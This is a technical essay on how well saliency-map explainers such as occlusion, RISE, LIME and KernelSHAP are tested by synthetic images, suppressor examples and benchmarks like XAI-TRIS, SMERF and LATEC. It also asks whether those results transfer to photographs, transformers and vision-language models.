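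Before using either network, the experimenter could test the explainers on a program that returns the fraction of the object still visible and ignores its surface. With the same masks, occlusion and RISE must return identical maps for the plain and striped versions. LIME and KernelSHAP must also do so on a fixed grid, provided that LIME's sample weights depend only on the mask. The maps could differ only if LIME or KernelSHAP used superpixels instead, and the size of the difference would measure the effect of segmentation.

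The experimenter would first check that the shape network gives the same output for complete plain and striped objects. If it does, and the superpixel maps differ while the grid maps agree, the segmentation is responsible. If the grid maps differ too, the network must respond differently to plain and striped objects when they are partly hidden. Its outputs for the masked pictures, and for a picture filled with stripes alone, would help explain why.

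The surface network should be tested separately with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the striped surface visible. If a quarter is enough for the network to make its prediction, a blank occlusion map would not be evidence against the explainer.

The stripes should also vary in width. Quickshift may merge very fine stripes into one superpixel but separate wide ones, so a test with a single width could miss the effect or exaggerate it. The experimenter should therefore record the number of superpixels at each width.

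## Do the maps show what the model uses or what stands out?

An accurate model may use a part of the picture that by itself carries no information about the answer. For example, the bare wall next to an object can reveal how strong the light is, which helps the model judge the object's true brightness. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. Researchers disagree about whether a saliency map should mark suppressors. Some also suspect that saliency maps mark bright or sharp-edged regions whether or not the model uses them. In both cases the map marks regions unrelated to the answer, but it is wrong about the model only if the model doesn't use those regions.

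### Two features and a subtraction

Suppose that the answer $s$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that $n$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The model receives two features:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The second feature is noise, so a model that uses only $x_2$ is right half the time. A model that uses only the sign of $x_1$ is right 63% of the time. The best model computes $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$ and is always right, so it needs $x_2$ even though $x_2$ is independent of the answer.

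If $s=1$ and $n=3$, then $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$. The table shows the scores for this case when the fill value is 0, the mean of both features.

| Explainer | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME without a penalty | 4 | −3 |
| RISE, $p=0.5$ (an irrelevant feature scores 0.5) | 2.5 | −1 |
| Shapley value, conditional version | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The last row uses the version of the Shapley value that averages over inputs consistent with what is visible. Once $x_1=4$ is known, the expected value of $s$ is 0.42, so adding $x_2$ raises it by 0.58. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds nothing, so its score is the average of the two, 0.29. This version makes the score of $x_2$ smaller in magnitude and changes its sign, but doesn't bring it to zero.

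With a fixed fill, the score also grows in magnitude with the noise. If $n$ were 30, $x_2$ would score −30 while the answer stayed at 1. In 2023, Wilming and colleagues used a two-feature example to prove that many popular explainers can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance. In experiments with linear models in 2022, they had found that popular model-agnostic explainers credit suppressors.

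### Is the suppressor's score a mistake?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the answer. If a map highlights a feature without that association, they count it as a false positive, even if the model uses the feature. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) adopts the same condition for its benchmark. The condition makes sense for many uses of saliency maps. A doctor looking for signs of a disease, for example, would be misled by a mark on healthy tissue that only helps the model correct for the scanner.

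The opposing view is that the map correctly shows what the function uses. If a faulty sensor adds 1 to $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, the model's output falls by 1. Someone checking how the model can fail needs to know about $x_2$, and a map that assigned $x_2$ zero would hide the risk. This view follows from the earlier distinction between features that determine the label and features that influence the output.

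A model-agnostic explainer with a fixed fill cannot satisfy the first view on every data set. In a second data set, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be independent and the answer could be their difference, such as the profit from an income and a cost. The best model is again $x_1 - x_2$. An explainer that can only run the model gets the same outputs in both cases and returns the same scores, but $x_2$ is informative only in the second data set. By the standard of Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, the scores must therefore be wrong for at least one of the two. Testing the data directly for an association between $x_2$ and the answer would supply the missing information.

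A high score on a suppressor is an error only if someone reads the map as a list of informative features. Many users do, and then the error matters even though the explainer has measured the model correctly.

### Tetrominoes on smooth noise

XAI-TRIS moves the problem from two numbers to images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each picture contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. There are 40,000 pictures for each combination of task and background, and four tasks:

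- In the linear task, a T appears near the top left corner or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- The multiplicative task has the same shapes in the same places, but they scale the background's values instead of adding to them.
- In the rigid task, the T or L can be anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- The XOR task has both shapes in every picture. Each is added or subtracted, and the class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

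The ground truth is the pixels the shapes cover. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both positions, because an empty corner is as informative as a filled one.

The backgrounds are noise drawn separately for every pixel, the same noise after heavy smoothing, and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because neighbouring pixels then have similar values, so a model can estimate the noise under a shape from the pixels beside it and subtract it. The accuracy of a linear model on the linear task is consistent with this. It rose from 90% with separate noise to 100% with smoothed noise, although the shape was fainter in the smoothed pictures.

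Clark and colleagues ran sixteen explainers on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional one. In most cases the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on separate noise. The share of importance inside the shape dropped most in the rigid task. The researchers attribute the drop to suppressors, but they also tuned the strength of the shapes in each setting to reach at least 80% accuracy. As a result, the shape's weight in the rigid task was 0.575 on separate noise and 0.375 on smoothed noise, and in the multiplicative task it fell from 0.64 to 0.04. Only the XOR task kept the weight the same, at 0.1, so it best isolates the effect of the suppressors.

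They also scored four "maps" that ignore the model: two edge detectors, random values and the picture itself. One edge detector, the Laplace filter, beat nearly all the explainers in the rigid and XOR tasks on smoothed noise. The filter has an advantage there because it computes four times the difference between a pixel and the average of its four neighbours. This is another form of the subtraction $x_1-x_2$, and it removes most of the noise from the picture. An explainer instead has to divide credit among the pixels that enter the subtraction, including the neighbours if the model uses them. Since the filter scored well without using the model, a high score on this ground truth doesn't require any knowledge of the model.

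The result again depends on which score is used. Most explainers beat the four model-free maps in most settings on precision, which is the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels that lie on the shape.

LIME often failed to give a sensible map for any of the three models at 64 × 64 pixels. Clark and colleagues suspect a problem with images of that size, since LIME did better on 8 × 8 images. They used the Captum library's default settings and list no grouping of pixels into superpixels. If LIME treated every pixel as a unit, it had to estimate 4,096 coefficients for the large images and only 64 for the small ones. The tetromino also covers 4 pixels in the small images and 256 in most tasks with the large ones, so hiding one of its pixels has far less effect in the large images. If LIME did work on single pixels, the 2023 result is weak evidence of how it performs with sensible superpixels.

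None of the sixteen explainers was best in every case. KernelSHAP was one of them, but the paper plots its scores without discussing them. Shapley value sampling, another model-agnostic method, estimates the same quantity by averaging over random orders of the features. It performed much like two white-box approximations, DeepSHAP and Gradient SHAP. Permutation feature importance, which swaps a pixel's values between pictures and also needs only the model's outputs, did well on the convolutional network in many tasks but poorly on the fully connected one.

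### Letters and boxes with known rules

In XAI-TRIS, the ground truth would stay the same even if a model used only part of a shape, or used the background. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tried to control what the model uses. Their benchmark, SMERF, has black 64 × 64 pixel images with up to three white objects at random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. There are twelve combinations of objects, and a rule assigns the labels.

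| Kind of reasoning | Rule |
|---|---|
| Simple | 1 if the large box is present |
| Simple | 1 if the letter is B, 0 if it is A |
| Complex | 1 if both boxes are present |
| Complex | If the large box is present, the small box decides; otherwise the letter decides |

Three more complex rules swap the roles of the objects in the last rule. Kim and colleagues trained a network on each rule and tested it separately on every combination that has a label. Each network was at least 90% accurate on every combination, and usually close to 100%. Since the combinations differ by single objects, this is good evidence that each network follows its rule.

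An explainer succeeds on a combination if more than half of the importance it assigns lies on the right objects. For the simple rules, most methods averaged above half, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backprop. Even with a simple rule, adding irrelevant objects drew importance away from the relevant one. For the complex rules, the average was mostly below half, and only a version of LRP, on the rule that needs both boxes, succeeded on every combination. Results were even worse when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

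All these explainers, even DeepSHAP, need gradients or access to the network's layers, so SMERF has no results for occlusion, RISE, LIME or KernelSHAP. It would suit those methods unusually well, because covering a white object with black produces another picture from the training set. This avoids the usual problem of out-of-distribution images as long as the masks cover whole objects. With the rule that needs both boxes, occlusion should give each box 1, KernelSHAP should give each 0.5, and both methods should give the letter 0.

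Under the conditional rule, thirteen of the fifteen method variants got their lowest score on pictures with the large box and a B, where most gave the letter more importance than the box. In these pictures the large box is present and the small box is missing, so the rule gives label 0, and the ground truth marks only the large box. Hiding the large box makes the label depend on the letter, and a B gives label 1. The probability of label 0 therefore falls from 1 to 0, and occlusion gives the box a score of 1. Hiding the letter doesn't change the probability, so the letter scores 0.

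KernelSHAP also needs the output for a picture with both objects hidden. The rule has no label for an empty picture, so the network never trained on one and its output $u$ could be anything between 0 and 1. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{box}} = 1 - \tfrac{u}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{letter}} = -\tfrac{u}{2}.$$

If $u$ is 0.5, the box gets 0.75 and the letter −0.25. After taking absolute values, a quarter of the importance lies on an object that explainers should avoid according to the ground truth. The negative score is still reasonable, because the letter would have decided the label if the box had been absent. The score therefore doesn't show that KernelSHAP marks whatever is visible.

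### Cats, dogs and a watermark

The strongest evidence that maps follow what stands out comes from *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026), which revisits a well-known success of LRP. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars. The map marked a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly in one class, and they concluded that the method had revealed a shortcut. The 2026 study examines whether LRP would have marked the watermark even if the classifier had not used it.

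The team used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 × 128 pixels. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with some text. The team made three versions of the training set. In the informative version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In the uninformative version, half of each class had it. The third version had no watermarks. The team trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, from five random splits of the data and five random starts.

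The next table gives the networks' performance as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat.

| Training set | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally on both | Test: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally on both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The performance of the networks in the top row fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the class, so these networks had clearly learned the shortcut. A method that detects shortcuts should highlight the watermark much more strongly for them than for the other networks.

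To test this, Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture, ignoring signs. A value of 1 means the area is as important as the picture's average. Here are the results for pictures of cats, with the watermark present and then absent.

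| Explainer (all white-box) | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 / 1.10 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 2.38 / 1.16 |
| LRP, ε version | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
| LRP, αβ version | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |

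The Laplace filter, which ignores the network, scored 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. All five explainers marked the watermark in all three columns, most strongly for networks trained without it. Across all pictures and training sets, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in relative importance, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% to 3%. The effect of training was statistically significant and in the right direction, but far too small to help a user who has one network and one map. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

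Training without watermarks made more of a difference, explaining up to 33% of the variance when compared with uninformative training. The maps therefore depended partly on what the network had learned, and Clark and colleagues say they can't completely rule out informativeness or novelty as influences.

Comparing 3% with 67% also exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A watermark is either added to a picture or not, whereas the two training sets differ only in how the watermarks were distributed. A network trained on the uninformative set may also use the watermark as a suppressor, to remove its effect on the part of the animal underneath. If it does, a map of what the network uses should mark the watermark in both columns.

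### The same picture with its numbers reversed

Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same and newly trained networks performed the same. But for Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area in all three settings. Integrated gradients behaved the same way, except for networks trained without watermarks, where the importance did not visibly shift. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still gave the area more importance.

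Reversing the code leaves the edges intact, so edges cannot be the main cause for the methods that changed direction. The pixel values themselves seem to be the cause. A pale watermark is far from a reference of zero under the usual code but close to it under the reversed one. Occlusion and KernelSHAP would have the same problem with a fill value of 0, as in the constant-shift test.

The lightness experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, coded by hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were lighter. In the uninformative version, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter was lighter. The third version had only normal lightness. Networks trained on the informative version used lightness to tell the classes apart, scoring 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when lightness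 was no longer related to the class.

Darkness and brightness were equally informative, so a method that tracks information should give the lightness channel more importance in both dark and bright pictures. Deconvolution did this for networks trained on the informative version and correctly showed no noticeable effect for the other networks. The remaining four methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

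### Did the watermark change the output?

Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the picture dominate these maps, largely independently of the model. They tested one kind of convolutional network, used default settings, and did not control the information in the animals themselves, which may have received as much importance as the watermark or more. The most important limit for model-agnostic methods is that all five explainers, including Gradient SHAP, use gradients or pass scores back through the layers. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP therefore remain untested on these pictures.

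Maps that mark the watermark as important for networks that had never seen one do not necessarily ignore the model, because a new pattern can change a network's output. The performance figures suggest that this one did. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 when half of each class had a watermark, and 0.85 when most of the marked pictures were dogs. If the watermark had no effect, the three scores would be about the same. The score was lowest when the watermark was mostly on dogs, so on average it probably pushed the output towards "cat". A map that marked it would then be right about the model.

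The experimenter can settle this without any mask, because every test picture exists in both versions. The effect of the watermark on one picture is

$$d = f(x_{\text{marked}}) - f(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

preferably measured on the raw class score, which doesn't level off near 0 and 1 as a probability does. The next step is to run each explainer on the marked picture and add up the signed scores on the watermark. If the map shows what the model uses, this sum should follow $d$ from picture to picture and from network to network. If the map shows what stands out, the sum should grow as the watermark becomes more opaque, even among pictures for which $d$ stays near zero. The published measure can't distinguish the two, since it drops the signs and divides by the total.

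Suppressors complicate this check. In the two-feature example, let $n$ be the watermark, which lies over the object in $x_1$ and over bare background in $x_2$. Removing it from both places sets $n$ to 0 and leaves the output at $s$, so $d=0$. Removing only the background part changes the output from 1 to 4. Removing the whole watermark can therefore miss that the model uses it, so the experimenter needs a third version of each picture, with the watermark removed only where it doesn't cover the animal. A network that ignores the watermark gives the same output for all three versions, while one that subtracts it gives a different output only for the third.

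A control with a guaranteed answer is easy to build for model-agnostic explainers. A small program can paint the watermark's area grey before the image reaches the trained network. The combined model then can't depend on that area, however bright the watermark is. Occlusion with a patch inside the area and exact Shapley values must both return exactly 0 there, and plain RISE must return its usual score for irrelevant pixels, apart from sampling noise. An edge detector would still mark the watermark. So when a model does not depend on a region, occlusion and exact Shapley values cannot mark it merely because it stands out.

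They can still go wrong in practice. A superpixel may follow the watermark's outline but also include part of the animal's ear, which adds the ear's importance to the watermark's score. In an ordinary network, the patch used to cover the watermark may also change the output. Filling the patch with pixels from the clean picture avoids that, and the occlusion score for the whole watermark then equals $d$. Repeating the run with grey and black fills would show how much of the usual score comes from the patch.

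### Trained networks and random ones

A blunter test is whether a map depends at all on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the maps at each stage. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

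The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, as their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. Their maps of one photograph still showed a recognisable bird after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. Adebayo and colleagues explain that these methods roughly multiply the picture by a gradient, so the picture remains visible even if the gradient is noise. They also showed that several methods behave like edge detectors on a network with a single random convolution, which suggests that the architecture alone can put edges into a map.

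Yona and Greenfeld replied in 2021 that the task can produce similar maps. If two networks can only respond to the same part of a picture, their correct maps will overlap however different the networks are. For example, when a digit is handwritten on a black background, filling parts of the picture with black leaves the background unchanged, so all the importance has to lie on the strokes.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the strokes cover a fraction $q$ of the picture, that both maps are zero elsewhere, and that the scores on the strokes are random and unrelated. The rank correlation of the absolute scores is then

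$$\rho = \frac{3(1-q)}{3(1-q)+q^2}.$$

For $q=0.2$, the correlation of absolute scores is 0.98, although the two maps share only the position of the digit. If positive and negative scores are equally likely, the correlation of signed scores is 0. Adebayo and colleagues found the same combination for integrated gradients. A high correlation of absolute scores is therefore weak evidence against an explainer when most of the picture is blank. Comparing the maps only on the strokes would remove the problem.

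The reply is weaker against Guided Backprop's failure on photographs. Their backgrounds aren't blank, and there is no reason to expect a network with random weights to depend on the same pixels in the same proportions as a trained one.

Adebayo and colleagues designed their tests to apply to any method but did not try them on a black-box explainer. If both networks' outputs hardly vary and the experimenter uses the same masks for both, plain RISE produces similar maps, because each is roughly the average mask. LIME and KernelSHAP maps of the same picture share superpixel borders, which raises any measure of visual similarity even if the scores are unrelated. Comparing the superpixel scores instead of the map images avoids this.

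A better comparison uses two working networks that need different parts of the same picture. SMERF has such a pair, because one of its simple rules depends only on the large box and the other only on the letter. When a picture contains both objects, the two correct maps share no pixels. In one example from Kim and colleagues, integrated gradients made the large box look most important even for the network that uses only the letter. Nobody has reported testing occlusion with a black patch over the whole box, but it should do better, because the letter network's accuracy is the same with and without the box.

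## Which findings carry over to photographs and other models?

Experiments on artificial images produce counterexamples, mechanisms and measured rates, which differ in how far they hold beyond the images tested.

A counterexample refutes the claim that a method always works, however well the method does on photographs. For instance, when either of two cells is enough for a model, occlusion with one-cell patches scores both at zero although the model uses both, so occlusion doesn't always mark what a model uses. The counterexample doesn't show how often photographs contain such duplicate evidence. It also depends on correct ground truth, which is certain for a short program but not for a trained network.

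A mechanism follows from a method's formula and carries over wherever the mechanism's assumptions hold. Covering a region with its own colour leaves the picture unchanged, so occlusion gives that region a score of zero for any model and any picture. The formulas for how RISE's scores shrink with object size assume much more, for example that the model outputs 1 when the whole object is visible and 0 otherwise. A network that is 70% confident when it sees half a dog breaks that assumption, but the user can still measure its response to partly hidden dogs and redo the calculation.

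Error rates and rankings are measured on particular images, models and settings, and may not hold for others. In the experiment that added glasses to faces, the ranking of the explainers changed from one face to the next. This shows that no explainer always ranks first, but we can't infer from it how they would rank on other faces.

### No failures in 100 images

Suppose that an explainer marks the right region in all 100 images from a generator. If its true failure rate is $r$, the probability of 100 successes is $(1-r)^{100}$. This falls to 5% at

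$$r = 1-0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03,$$

so the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 images without a failure. One failure among the 100 would raise the bound to 4.7%.

The calculation requires independent images and a definition of failure fixed in advance. If the 100 images are five faces, each varied in 20 small steps, they are closer to five independent tests, and five successes only put the failure rate below 45%. The same problem arises with networks, because a hundred images explained for one network still test only one network.

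Even with independent images, the 3% applies only to that generator. It could be extended to photographs if no kind of picture were more than $c$ times as common among photographs as among the generated images. The failure rate on photographs would then be at most $c$ times the generator's, so $c=10$ would give a bound of 30%. But a program that draws circles and triangles never draws a dog or a street, so no finite $c$ exists and the 3% doesn't limit the failure rate on photographs. For example, the generator might draw only black and white shapes while the explainer uses grey fill. The fill would then never match a shape, but it would match many of the elephants in a collection of elephant photographs.

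### Eight data sets, from digits to photographs

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, tested how well results transfer between data sets. They compared 17 explainers, including LIME and KernelSHAP (the text gives 14, but the table lists 17). Two of the eight data sets have greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, three have colour images of 32 × 32, and three, including ImageNet, have photographs of 224 × 224. They ran the explainers on 256 correctly classified images from each set. To compute most of their scores, they hid parts of the image and recorded the model's output, and they used random maps as a baseline.

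On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most explainers beat the random maps on nearly every score. On FashionMNIST, a set of same-sized pictures of clothes, several white-box methods did much worse, although the network had the same architecture. Testing only on an easy data set can therefore miss differences that appear on a slightly harder one.

Some results on MNIST's handwritten digits did not hold on other data sets. DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on most MNIST images by almost every score, but the two were close on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of images by most scores. XRAI, a white-box method that scores whole regions, passed the test with randomised weights on MNIST, as its inventors had reported, but failed it on other data sets.

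These reversals concern white-box methods. LIME and KernelSHAP behaved much like other methods that produce coarse maps. On the larger colour images, they scored higher than fine-grained gradient methods on some metrics and lower on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that coarse and fine maps may need different tests.

The networks also changed with the image size, from a small one with two convolutional layers for the digits to a ResNet18 for the photographs, so differences in the results could come from the images, the model or both. The fill used in scoring also mattered. On ImageNet, the correlation between scores with a constant fill and scores with random noise was 0.85 for deletion but only 0.54 for insertion.

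### The LATEC comparison

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, reached a partly different conclusion with a benchmark called LATEC. They applied 17 explainers to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. For each type of input, they used three data sets and three architectures, including a transformer. With 20 metrics, this gave 7,560 combinations.

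Klein and colleagues found that within one type of input, methods usually kept their rankings across data sets and architectures, except for activation-map methods and LRP. Rankings changed substantially between input types, especially for LIME, KernelSHAP and the activation-map methods. The table shows median ranks (lower is better) over the eleven metrics of faithfulness, which is how well a map matches the model's behaviour.

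| Explainer | Images (of 17) | Volumes (of 17) | Volumes, eight metrics | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| LIME | 16 | 9 | 12.5 | 6 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 8 | 11 | 7 |

The "eight metrics" column leaves out three metrics whose published ranks for volumes look like an error. Each of the 17 explainers has the same rank on all three, and most of the ranks follow the order in which the table lists the methods. Without these metrics, LIME and KernelSHAP fall from the middle of the ranking to the lower half.

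LIME and KernelSHAP did better on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions than the images. Klein and colleagues advise against using either method for high-dimensional inputs, partly because the methods' results depend on superpixels or grids that take a long time to tune. If the lower number of dimensions explains the better results, a good result for LIME on small pictures of shapes would overstate how well it works on photographs.

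The disagreement with Gevaert and colleagues is smaller than it looks. LATEC's image sets are ImageNet, retinal scans and aerial pictures, none of them as small or simple as MNIST, and Klein and colleagues expect rankings to transfer only if the data are not too different. Gevaert and colleagues found the clearest reversals between digits and photographs. Moving from pictures of shapes to photographs resembles moving from digits to photographs, so the LATEC result offers little support for expecting rankings to carry over from shapes to photographs.

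The correct map is unknown in both benchmarks. Their metrics have many of the same problems as the explainers, including masked images that are unfamiliar to the model, and they often conflict with each other. On images, occlusion ranked second of 17 by one faithfulness metric and sixteenth by another. Metrics agreed about occlusion significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases, while for KernelSHAP they did so in a large majority.

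### Vision transformers

A model-agnostic explainer uses only a model's outputs, but a vision transformer's outputs for masked pictures may differ from those of a convolutional network. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, from August 2026, compares 13 explainers on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 photographs. The table shows how often the highest point of the map fell inside a box around the object.

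| Explainer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random point | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

LIME ranks first on the two middle networks and last on EfficientViT-B1. Across all eight networks and the methods that apply to each, the rankings had a mean correlation of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. By this score, a ranking from a convolutional network poorly predicts the ranking on a transformer.

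It is less clear that the explainers themselves got worse. The score measures whether a map highlights the object, so it may be lower for MaxViT-S because that network relies more on the background than ResNet-50 does. The networks also ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the effects of architecture and size can't be separated cleanly. A stricter score, the share of importance inside the object's exact outline, covers only the gradient and activation-map methods.

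RISE had the best average rank for stability under small changes to the picture, and LIME was among the worst. Part of the gap may be due to LIME drawing new random samples. The study fixed the random seed for RISE but does not list LIME among the methods with a fixed seed.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in words. An explainer can treat the probability of the reply as the output $f(x)$, but *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes research on such models as far less developed than research on ImageNet classifiers. The choice of units matters here too. For CLIP, which matches pictures with text, *Less is More* (2025) reports noticeably different results for superpixels than for regions from a general segmentation network.

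In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a ground truth for real pictures. They asked six models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as a disease. They kept an X-ray only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image generator removed the finding from the area experts had marked, and gave the same answer when the generator altered the rest of the picture. This left 1,880 samples with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning.

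The next table shows results, in per cent, for direct answers on one of the three X-ray collections. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies in the experts' boxes, and recall is the share of the boxes that the explainer marked. F1 combines the two.

| Explainer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 60.3 | 36.7 | 33.5 |
| RISE | 50.4 | 24.2 | 30.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (white-box) | 39.3 | 99.9 | 54.8 |
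| MedFocus | 64.7 | 80.1 | 67.5 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the 11 existing explainers they tested reliably finds the evidence. Ranking them by F1 alone would be misleading. Gradient-weighted attention had the highest F1 of the 11, but its recall was close to 100% on all three collections, which suggests that it marked nearly the whole picture. Occlusion had the highest precision of the 11 on every collection.

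MedFocus, the method Xiong and colleagues propose, blackens one anatomical region at a time, such as a lung, and measures how much the probability of the model's reply falls. This is occlusion with better patches. The mechanism behind occlusion therefore seems to carry over to these models, while ordinary occlusion scores low because of its patches and settings.

The sample selection favors occlusion because it keeps only findings whose removal changes the model's answer. It excludes X-rays in which either of two areas alone is enough for that answer, and occlusion would return zero on those. The experts' boxes may also include tissue that the model ignores, which lowers the recall of a correct map.

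### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Suppose that cells A and B of a picture always have the same value, 0 or 1, and that this value is the label. One model uses only A, another uses only B, and a third averages the two. All three are always right. The table gives each model's correct occlusion scores for a picture in which both cells are 1, with fill value 0. Because the two cells are interchangeable in the data, a ground truth based on the data alone gives each 0.5. The last column shows how much each model's scores overlap with this ground truth, measured by the sum of pixelwise minima.

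| Model | Correct score of A | Correct score of B | Overlap with data-based truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reads B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Averages both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A perfect explainer loses half its points on the first two models, while one that marks both cells regardless of the model gets a full score on all three.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people tell conflicting stories of one crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes the effect as near-optimal models for the same task relying on different features. Researchers call a group of such models a Rashomon set. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) gives formal definitions, with a tolerance $\epsilon$ for how much worse than the best model a member may be.

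The effect occurs because training rewards correct answers regardless of how the network reaches them. If several cues predict the label, the starting weights and the order of the training pictures can determine which cue a network learns. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) argues that the problem is worse in large, flexible families of models and that higher accuracy has not removed it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared SHAP's feature rankings across the ten best models for each of 81 tabular data sets. For a substantial minority of features, the ranks differed widely between models.

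High accuracy therefore can't show that a data-based ground truth fits a particular network. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a ground truth is trustworthy only for hand-built models. That is stricter than necessary, because an experimenter can also measure how a trained network responds when parts of the picture are removed, or test it on every combination of objects, as SMERF does. In the example above, a picture with A at 1 and B at 0 distinguishes the three models.

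The same example shows a problem with a common requirement for explainers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, write that two networks with identical outputs across a data set should get identical maps. The three models agree on every picture in the data set, but their correct maps differ because the models respond differently once one cell is hidden. The requirement is reasonable only if the outputs agree on all possible inputs, including masked ones. Model-agnostic explainers then satisfy it automatically, as long as they use the same masks.

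*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues, October 2026) bears on this question only indirectly. The researchers classified patients and healthy people from tables of similarities between parts of the brain. They trained the same type of classifier, a support-vector machine, with two measures of the distance between people, then suppressed one brain region or recording channel at a time and recorded the change in the classifier's score.

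| Data | Area under the ROC curve, two distances | Rank correlation of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Structural brain scans | 0.825 and 0.826 | 0.78 |
| Functional brain scans | 0.709 and 0.718 | 0.66 |
| Electrical recordings | 0.698 and 0.688 | 0.84 |

The two classifiers were about equally accurate but ranked the parts differently. This doesn't show that the importance scores were wrong. On the functional scans the classifiers gave the same label to only 86.7% of people, so they were different models, and each ranking may be correct for its own classifier. Amoroso and colleagues did not test image saliency maps or deep networks.

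### Are toy images too easy or too hard?

Synthetic experiments tend to use small networks and images with few cues and clean borders, which can make a saliency method look better than it would on photographs. For instance, covering one cue in a photograph may barely change the model's output if other cues remain, which lowers the occlusion score. This can't happen in an image with a single cue. Clean borders also make it easy for superpixels to follow an object, which helps LIME and KernelSHAP. Success on synthetic images is therefore weak evidence of success on photographs.

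Failing a synthetic test is more informative than passing one. Lee and colleagues compare their tests to unit tests for single functions, and say they kept the tests simple on purpose to isolate one behaviour at a time. A program that passes its unit tests may still have faults, but a failed test shows that it needs attention. Likewise, if an explainer can't find one square on a plain background, we need some other reason to trust it on a photograph of a crowded street.

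A saliency method can fail completely more often on toy images than on photographs. By default, for example, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its mean colour. A uniform square that makes up one superpixel therefore looks the same when hidden, and it scores zero. Fur and leaves vary in colour, so the same fill changes the picture.

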